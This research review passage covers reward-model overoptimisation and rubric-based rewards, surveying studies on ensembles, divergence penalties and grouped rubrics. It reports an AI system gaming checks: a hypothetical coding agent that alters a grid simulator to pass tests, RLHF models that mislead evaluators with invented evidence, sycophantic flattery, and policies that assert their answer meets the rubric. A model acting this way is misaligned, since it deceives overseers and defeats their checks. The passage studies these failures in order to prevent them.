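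This theorem doesn't require error and quality to be independent, but Kwa and colleagues' results on stronger selection do. Suppose a developer keeps only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, then raises the threshold without limit. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the selected answers returns to that of unselected ones. At very high thresholds, an answer nearly always passes because of a huge error, which is unrelated to its quality. If error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, the best policy's average quality instead rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that quality has no upper bound.

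*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same additive model and finds a similar division between thin-tailed and thick-tailed errors. Normal errors produce only a very weak Goodhart effect, but errors with a thicker power-law tail than the goal's make score and goal negatively correlated among the top scores. If the error is independent of the goal, the answers that score above a threshold can't be worse on average than answers overall, because a better answer with the same error gets a higher score. Independent error can therefore cancel the gains from optimisation, but it can't explain why answers would become worse than they were before optimisation.

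Kwa and colleagues' theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them, and such policies can't exist if the reward is bounded. They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's rewards looked roughly normally distributed on 16,000 answers from an ordinary chat model. A direct search for text with extreme rewards found nothing dangerous. A policy that produced the best result 1% of the time would diverge from the original model by 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed too.

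These findings leave a puzzle, since light-tailed, independent errors should not cause overoptimisation, yet Gao and colleagues measured it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, and they give an example. Quality is normal with variance 1. The reward model scores answers exactly if their quality is below −1 or above 1, but adds normal noise with variance 4 to those in between. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Keeping answers that score above 1 gives an average quality of about 0.74, but raising the threshold to 3 lowers it to about 0.34, because most answers that score so highly are mediocre ones with lucky errors. (The paper gives the eventual limit as 0. With these numbers it is 1, the upper edge of the noisy range, but quality still doesn't grow without bound.)

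### Omitted goals and limits on improvement

A score can also fail because of what it leaves out, even if it is accurate about everything it covers. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent with limited resources whose principal values several attributes of the world, only some of which are included in the proxy. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any such proxy indefinitely drives the principal's utility arbitrarily low.

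Suppose a model can spend ten units of effort on an answer. It spends a units on adding material and b on checking it, the quality is ln a + ln b, and the score rewards only material. Moving a from 2 to 5 raises quality from 2.77 to 3.22. Quality then falls to 2.20 at a = 9 and just below zero at a = 9.9, because the added material takes effort away from checking. The logarithm lets quality fall without limit as b approaches zero. If an unchecked answer had some worst possible value, the loss would stop there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that the principal can do better by using a reward that covers the whole state or by updating the proxy over time.

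*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains geometrically why performance on the goal rises and then falls. A policy's occupancy measure records how often it takes each action in each situation. In a fixed environment, the average reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the attainable combinations of frequencies form a convex solid with flat faces. The paper assumes that the optimiser moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. When it reaches a face, it can't go further in that direction, so it moves along the surface.

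Suppose an answer varies in two dimensions, information i and padding p, each between 0 and 1. True quality is i − 0.2p and the proxy is i + 0.2p. The directions in which they increase fastest are only 23 degrees apart. Starting from i = 0 and p = 0.5, the optimiser mainly adds information, and true quality rises from −0.10 to 0.86. The answer then contains all the information it can, so the optimiser can raise the proxy further only by adding padding, which lowers true quality to 0.80.

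The proxy makes the same mistake about padding everywhere in this example, so the fall doesn't require unfamiliar answers or unusual noise. It begins when the optimiser can no longer improve both rewards at once. The paper also uses the geometry to derive a rule for stopping early. For a language model, the solid would have far too many dimensions to map, so the account is more useful for explaining a fall than for predicting one.

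### Very large outcome spaces

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, for very capable agents, developers may be unable to describe what they want in enough detail to avoid these problems. They study objectives that score only outcomes, regardless of how the agent achieved them. Their agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

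They compare two kinds of ignorance. An untrained robot acting at random will probably fall over, which is useless but does little harm. A superintelligent robot pursuing a randomly chosen reward would rearrange the world to suit it, which would probably be disastrous. "Catastrophe" in their sense means falling below a threshold between these two levels of performance. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

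$$\frac{1}{p}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\big).$$

Here V† is the threshold, and v is the average true reward from optimising the best uninformed reward function, plus half a standard deviation. Bern(q) is a coin flip that lands heads with probability q. The probability p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. This probability matters because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, and so must in effect supply a long list of acceptable alternatives.

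With invented values of V† = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is a lot but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues have far larger numbers in mind, perhaps terabytes for one outcome and millions or billions of outcomes. The KL factor grows only with the logarithm of 1/v, so reaching terabytes would require good outcomes to be almost unimaginably rare.

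The argument also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one gives no information about another, and that rewards are unrelated to which outcomes the agent can attain. Reward models, however, are useful because they generalise from some answers to others. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes that share a reward. They find that the bound stays as large if the outcomes in a cluster tend to be attainable or unattainable together, but leave other forms of generalisation to future work.

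As an example of a catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. Designers could patch this failure once they had found it, but they couldn't list every other one in advance. The researchers also prove that, under mild conditions, even a small amount of information about the true reward allows some proxy to beat the uninformed baseline if the optimisation is weak enough. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, establishes that a safe level of optimisation exists but doesn't specify what that level is.

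### Human approval as a proxy

All of these mechanisms can also make people's approval a less reliable guide to what is correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with two tasks that have known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each argument. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which.

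The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For questions, they used one reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments and another fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded passing the two simplest tests. This reward correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

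| Training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, the readers did worse than chance. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the decline. Training on actual correctness made the models more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

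The evaluators' comments and the outputs show that both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more convincing and its arguments more consistent. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test that a student wrote. In one case its program passed only 27% of the benchmark's full tests, compared with 58% for the earlier version's, yet the student who checked it thought it was correct. The study covers two tasks, small models and evaluators with limited time, so the size of the effect may be different for experts with more time. The programming result also depends on a reward that the researchers designed to imitate hurried checking.

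The following year, a commercial product went wrong in a similar way. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users found it sycophantic. It flattered them, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

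OpenAI presented this as an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from the other changes. It was more definite about how it decided to release the update. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update. Users' approval had influenced both the training and the release decision, so a trial that measured whether users liked the model was poorly suited to detecting that it had become too eager to please them.

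## What slows overoptimisation of a reward model, and how well?

To slow overoptimisation, developers can try to make the reward model harder to exploit, or they can limit how far they optimise the policy against it. One way to make exploitation harder is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores.

### Scoring with several reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$. They took the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

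$$\bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \left(R_i-\bar R\right)^2,$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. Suppose five reward models all give the correct tax answer a score of 1. Four of them give the impressive falsehood a 2, and the fifth gives it −2. The mean for the falsehood is 1.2, so it still beats the correct answer. Its lowest score is −2, and its penalised score with λ = 0.5 is −0.08, so under either of these rules the correct answer wins. But if all five models give the falsehood a 2, it scores 2 under every rule.

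Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. Each ensemble had five reward models that were trained on the same comparisons and differed only in their random seeds. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and served as the gold measure. In some runs the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

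The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 draws, or 8.4 nats, with reward models of 44 million parameters. The ensembles' final gold reward was about 30% higher than the average for single reward models, and about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. The gold reward did not fall anywhere in that range under the lowest-score and penalised rules, but it did fall under the mean when the labels were noisy.

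Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when the researchers added a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the gold reward considerably. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5 times during training on the mean score but only about 20% under the penalised rule. This suggests that caution helped by discouraging the policy from exploiting errors that only some members made, as the policy trained on the mean probably did.

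Four or five ensemble members gave most of the benefit. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) saves compute by putting three scoring heads on one shared model, and reports gold rewards similar to those from three separate models. However, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which such heads were less effective against reward hacking than members with their own small sets of adapted weights.

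The set-up used by Coste and colleagues favours ensembles. The gold model provided the labels, and the only errors were random reversals, so there was no systematic mistake for every member of the ensemble to learn.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks and varied the ensemble members more. They pretrained a T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each copy five times. This let them compare ensembles drawn from one pretraining run with ensembles drawn from five.

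The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time.

The Bradley–Terry formula ignores any constant added to all the rewards for a prompt, so one ensemble member's scores might all be too high to ever be the lowest, whatever it had learned. To make the members' rewards comparable before combining them, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty during training that kept the rewards for the two responses in each pair summing to nearly zero.

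With best-of-n on the Reddit summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above the starting policy's 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% with an ensemble from five. Under reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores sometimes fell while the training reward rose, most often with single reward models. With ensembles from five pretraining runs, this happened only when the members were of the smallest size.

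That larger judge was trained on the same human preferences as the ensembles and could share their errors, so the researchers also used PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on those preferences. PaLM 2 also favoured the ensembles, but its ratings showed more cases in which further optimisation made answers worse. A gold measure that shares training data with the proxy can therefore make a remedy look more effective than it is.

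The ensembles also failed in ways that were visible without a judge. In the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, although the summaries annotators preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which lowers the risk of getting one wrong.

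Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction once the answers no longer resembled the training data. Disagreement between members is a reasonable sign of uncertainty when answers are similar to the training data, but it can vanish when they are very different. A penalty on disagreement then has no effect, and adding more members of the same kind would not help.

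### Penalising distance from the starting policy

A distance penalty can work even when all the reward models agree, because it makes unfamiliar answers costly whatever their scores. The usual KL penalty is weak against rare answers with enormous proxy rewards, like those in the heavy-tailed example. Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalising the chi-squared divergence instead:

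$$\chi^2(\pi \parallel \pi_0)=\sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)}-1.$$

KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, while chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself. Raising an answer's probability from 1 in 10¹⁸ to 1 in 100,000 adds 0.0003 nats of KL divergence but increases the chi-squared divergence to about 100 million.

This measure also gives a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the starting policy's answers. Let $\tilde G$ and $G$ be the gains in average proxy and true reward, each in standard deviations under the starting policy. Then

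$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

To see why, we can split the standardised proxy into r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder uncorrelated with the true reward. A policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most √χ² standard deviations. Even if the remainder rises by that much, the rest of the proxy's gain must come from the true reward.

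The tax example has r = 0.83, and applying the bound to best-of-n gives these figures.

| Answers drawn (n) | Guaranteed change in gold reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +0.31 | +0.46 |
| 9 | +0.33 | +0.44 |
| 30 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 100 | −0.69 | −0.65 |

The guarantee is best at nine draws, where the gold reward is 0.82, close to the maximum of 0.84. However, r depends on the true reward. A developer could estimate r by having experts judge a sample of ordinary answers, but a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no impressive falsehoods. The estimate of r would then be 1, and the formula would set the penalty to zero.

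Laidlaw and colleagues compared KL and chi-squared penalties on a language model, using a larger reward model's score as the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94. Both prevented the collapse, but the difference between them is smaller than the spread among the KL runs (0.27). Each penalty's result is for the strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer cannot observe. The larger model is also an imperfect measure of quality. The researchers declined to train a policy on it for comparison because they found that it could be hacked too.

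*Correlated Proxies* makes a second proposal that matters more when a system acts over many steps. The usual penalty compares the actions two policies take in a given situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often the policies reach each situation and take each action there. The two comparisons are identical for a chatbot that gives a single answer. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. Slightly smaller doses at each step were a minor change in actions but led to very different blood glucose levels. The best chi-squared penalty on actions left the true reward at −74.8 (in thousands), slightly worse than the starting policy's −72.6. The penalty on situations and actions together raised it to −47.6, near the −43.4 from training on the true reward.

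### Pessimistic selection

Best-of-n has no separate control for caution. More draws give a better chance of finding a good answer and also a better chance of finding one that the reward model overrates. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, separate the two with a selection rule that amounts to a chi-squared penalty and needs no training of the policy. The rule gives each answer the probability

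$$\pi(y)=\pi_0(y)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-c}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, β sets the degree of caution and c makes the probabilities sum to one. The procedure first draws many answers to estimate c. It then draws a new batch and accepts each answer at random, with a chance proportional to the fraction in the formula, and returns the first that it accepts. Huang and colleagues call this pessimism because it limits how much a high score can count in favour of a rare answer.

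In the tax example, β = 0.2 gives c = 0.525. The rule then returns a correct answer 93% of the time and an impressive falsehood 7% of the time, for an average gold reward of 0.85. Once there are enough draws to estimate c well, further draws don't change this average, whereas best-of-1,000 falls to −1.00. But if β is too low, such as 0.01, the rule always returns the falsehood, and extra draws don't help.

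Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed β, performance will not fall below a certain level as the number of draws grows. They tested the pessimistic rule on several tasks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a general-purpose reward model to choose among the answers. Accuracy under best-of-n rose and then declined, while accuracy under the pessimistic rule levelled off. Whether a mathematics answer is correct doesn't depend on any reward model, so accuracy was an independent measure of success. Most of the open-ended writing that reward models score has no such measure.

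### Fresh labels

A developer can also correct the reward model as the policy changes. After some optimisation, annotators compare the new policy's answers, and the developer trains a new reward model on their choices before continuing. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their law for reinforcement learning. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, in k equal rounds. If every round follows the law with the same α and β, the gains add up to

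$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\ln\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d+\beta\ln k).$$

This exceeds the gain from a single round by βd ln k. With the invented values used earlier, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, one round to the peak at d = 4.5 gives a gold reward of 0.90, while covering the same distance in two rounds gives 1.52 and in four rounds gives 2.14. Retraining doesn't change the α term, so in this account it doesn't recover what the policy loses to ordinary noise in the score.

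The derivation assumes that distances add up across rounds, which fits how KL divergence grew in Gao and colleagues' runs. It also assumes that α and β stay constant, which is harder to believe. If both did, ten rounds could raise the peak to ten times its original height, or 9 standard deviations in the example. The formula even allows an unlimited gain over a fixed distance if the rounds are short enough, because the underlying law starts with an infinitely steep slope. The researchers accept that the result must fail beyond some number of rounds, and they leave testing the assumptions to later work.

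Two earlier findings suggest that each further round would help less. The policy that started with a higher gold reward gained less from optimisation, and a policy that has already been through several rounds also starts with a higher reward. Human labels may also get worse as the policy gets better at winning approval, as readers' judgements did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* uses a simulated gold model, so it cannot show whether people would correct such mistakes or pass them on to the next reward model.

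Aouad and colleagues measured slow gains from extra comparisons, but this result may not apply to retraining on fresh labels. All their comparisons came from one fixed policy, and their theorem assumes that the pairs are chosen without any knowledge of the rewards. Fresh labels are useful because they concentrate on the answers that the current reward model favours.

In adversarial training, an attacker tries to find high-scoring bad answers before the policy does, and the developer changes the scorer to catch them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this method to written rubrics in *Rubric Armor*, using one language model for both the attacks and the repairs. The method can remove only the flaws that the attacker finds and the checker recognises.

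No method of selecting answers can fully make up for errors in the scores. Huang and colleagues prove this for every method that works by sampling answers and reading their scores and probabilities. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error over the starting policy's answers. Let C be one plus the chi-squared divergence of the better policy that the developer hopes to match. For any such method, there are cases in which it falls short of that policy by at least

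$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

If the reward model's error ε is 0.1 and C is 100, the shortfall is 0.25. New labels or a better ensemble can reduce ε, which raises or delays the peak, and a well-chosen penalty can stop the policy near the peak. But C grows as the developer aims for answers that the starting policy rarely gives. At C = 10,000, ε would have to be ten times smaller to keep the same bound.

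## What happens when the criteria are written out as a rubric?

A reward model scores each answer without giving reasons. With a rubric, the developer writes down what a good answer to each prompt should contain, and a language model checks the answer against that list. People can read the list, argue about it and correct it. The score is still a proxy, and policies trained on it still reach a point where the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

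### From a checklist to a reward

Each prompt has its own rubric, which experts or, more often, a language model write in advance. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, give an example for the question of how the pH of water depends on temperature. It awards 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature, 9 for mentioning that ionisation absorbs heat, and 4 for noting that people should report a pH together with the temperature. A judge decides yes or no for each criterion, and the reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns:

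$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}.$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion i, and $s_i$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. If the rubric had only these three criteria, an answer that met the first and last would earn 14 of 23 points, or 0.61. Some rubrics also give negative weights to faults.

The policy usually receives only the user's prompt. The judge receives the rubric, and the policy learns what the rubric contains through the judge's scores. The studies below train the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

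The table shows how this can go wrong by applying an invented rubric to three answers about the letter from the tax office. The short answer gives the payment date and the reason for the letter in three sentences. The long one adds a page on other matters, gives the wrong time limit for appeals and leaves the payment date to the last paragraph. The final column is the long answer without the payment date.

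| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer | Long answer, no date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the date by which the user must pay | 6 | yes | yes | no |
| Explains why the tax office has written | 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| Mentions the right to appeal | 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Mentions payment by instalments | 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Mentions penalties for late payment | 2 | no | yes | yes |
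| Suggests professional advice | 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Reward | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The long answer gets twice the reward of the short one, even though a reader could easily miss the date in it and would learn something false about appeals. The long answer would still score higher if it left out the date, because the four easy criteria are worth 10 points together and the date is worth only 6.

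Every verdict in the table is correct, but the rubric has no criterion for whether the advice on appeals is right or whether the date is easy to find. A more careful judge applying the same rubric would therefore still give the long answer full marks. Judge error is a separate fault, which a more careful judge would correct. It would occur if the long answer said only that the user "has various rights" and the judge counted this as mentioning an appeal.

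### Credit for criteria that the answer does not meet

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two faults separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub, a large machine-written collection. In each field they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger, more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models that were not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers on the same rubrics, so any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's comes from the judging.

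Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

| Field and training judge | Agreement with panel before training | Share of new credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
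| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no trend |

With the weak judge, the training score rose steeply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had given credit that most of the panel rejected on only about 10% of the medical criteria. As with the reward model in the tax example, a judge's accuracy on the starting policy's answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on the answers that training will favour. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher panel scores, but the share of rejected credits rose by about the same 25 points.

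Results were similar with another judge on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy's score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps under the weak judge and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas under the strong judge it rose to about 0.32 and stayed there.

These results come from one training run per setting, and the panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on a separate set of answers. On a measure that balances accuracy on passes and fails, the panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 74 to 76. The strong judge did as well as the panel members, so some of the credits it gave during training that the panel rejected may have been deserved.

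The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. In 36% of 53,447 cases, the answer met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, the judge filled in something the answer left unsaid, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. GPT-5.4, one of the panel models, also described the reasons for each failure, so the categories partly reflect its interpretation.

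Running three frontier models throughout training is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. At each check they put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers and compared the probability the policy assigned to each answer with and without the rubric. A small difference means that the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric in its prompt. In all four runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, whereas the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it. The difference is therefore a plausible signal for early stopping, though the evidence comes from only four runs and two larger replications.

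A policy can also earn undeserved credit by stating that its answer is good. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned a student model on answers from a teacher model that was given the rubrics and told to maximise the score. They then trained the student by reinforcement learning on science rubrics, with the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B as judge. When asked to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a formula for how particles spread over energy levels, the trained model described the derivation it was supposedly giving. It also stated that the answer was factual and at least 7,000 words long, and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer full marks, but gave only 0.648 to another model's answer that contained actual formulas.

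After 600 steps, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers. The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with new instructions to ignore claims of correctness and quote the text that met each criterion. The average score over all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. In a second run, with a different instruction to the teacher, the policy learned to write outlines. One answer about solid-state drives contained the instruction "provide a quantitative example" but no example, and scored 30 out of 30.

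A better instruction therefore removed much of the false credit without requiring a better judge. The model's starting point also mattered. When the teacher had instead corrected the student's own answers word by word, the search flagged only 1.7% of answers after the same number of steps, and regrading lowered the average only from 0.894 to 0.889. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first student had copied boasts from its teacher's model answers and that reinforcement learning then amplified them. Neither student read a rubric, but the teacher had, so the first student may have picked up the rubric's language from those answers.

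### What the rubric leaves out

To test for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and asked the panel to compare its answers with the untrained model's. The panel's three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. On scales from 1 to 7, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

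This preference partly reflects the panel's instructions. For the comparison without a rubric, the judges were told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Someone who values completeness more might choose differently, but the drop in factual correctness would still be a loss.

The makeup of the rubrics may explain this. In a sample of nearly 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or free of some fault. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could mislead. Training raised the share of "contains" criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and fault criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues report this link as a correlation and didn't train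 on rebalanced rubrics to test it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger reversal of the same kind, with three training runs per method. It scored medical answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the HealthBench score on criteria specific to each conversation, the kind of score the model was trained on. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

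The trained policy responded to "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which is that the referral not be buried in the text. Most of the decline came early in training; in a repeat of the runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

Physicians wrote the criteria, but a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied them. Its grades agree with physicians' grades nearly as well as physicians' grades agree with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on HealthBench's measure), though clearly less well on complex answers. The size of the measured fall also depends on the judge. It was 8 points instead of 28 when the judge was a model from the same family as the training judge.

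Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained medical model, in 66% and 94% of the pairs on which they reached a firm decision. In science, however, one judge almost always preferred the trained model and the other the untrained one. In creative writing, both chose the trained model nearly every time. Being longer and fuller can make a medical answer worse, but it need not harm a story or a research summary.

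### Why adding up points invites this

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to missing criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it more to adding up points for separate criteria, which lets an answer make up for missing the one decision that matters by collecting easy points elsewhere. For example, a correct judgement about urgency and a reminder to drink water may carry similar weights, but the policy can already write the reminder.

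This incentive is visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and rescored them. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than the change from merely rephrasing an answer.

One proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. In a medical case, these might be ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's points if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. A language model does the grouping once, before training, and rewrites each group as a short description on which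 the judge gives a single verdict.

In the tax example, the date and the reason for the letter could form one group and the other four criteria a second, with each group worth 10 points. The long answer without the date then falls from 0.70 to 0.50, the same score as the short answer. The long answer with the date still gets full marks, because grouping alone doesn't penalise faults that the criteria don't cover. Failure clauses against burying the date and against wrong advice on appeals would reduce that answer's score to zero and leave the short answer at 0.50.

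Grouping also changes what each criterion is worth during training. If answers meet the criteria independently with probabilities $p_j$, then a small increase in $p_i$ raises the expected reward at the rate

$$\frac{W}{W_{\text{total}}}\prod_{j\neq i} p_j,$$

where W is the weight of the group and the product covers its other criteria. Under the sum, making the explanation of the letter 10 percentage points more likely adds 0.02 to the expected reward, whatever happens to the date. Under the grouping it adds 0.045 if answers give the date 90% of the time, but only 0.01 if they give it 20% of the time.

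The medical results for the 4-billion-parameter model separate the effect of grouping from other changes.

| Reward or change | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with important criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 |
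| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Sum, plus one criterion on answering the question | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric, plus the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Changing only how the judge's verdicts are turned into a reward recovers about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovers almost none. This is good evidence that summing the verdicts causes part of the loss. The strict all-or-nothing rule seems not to be essential, since asking the judge for one overall mark worked as well in medicine. In science, however, ProRubric helped more than either simpler alternative.

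Criteria missing from the rubric also matter. Adding one criterion, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, helped the ordinary sum nearly as much as grouping did. The paper doesn't count this criterion as part of its method because it covers almost the same things as the physicians' criteria. The result also supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, and combining the added criterion with grouping worked better than either alone.

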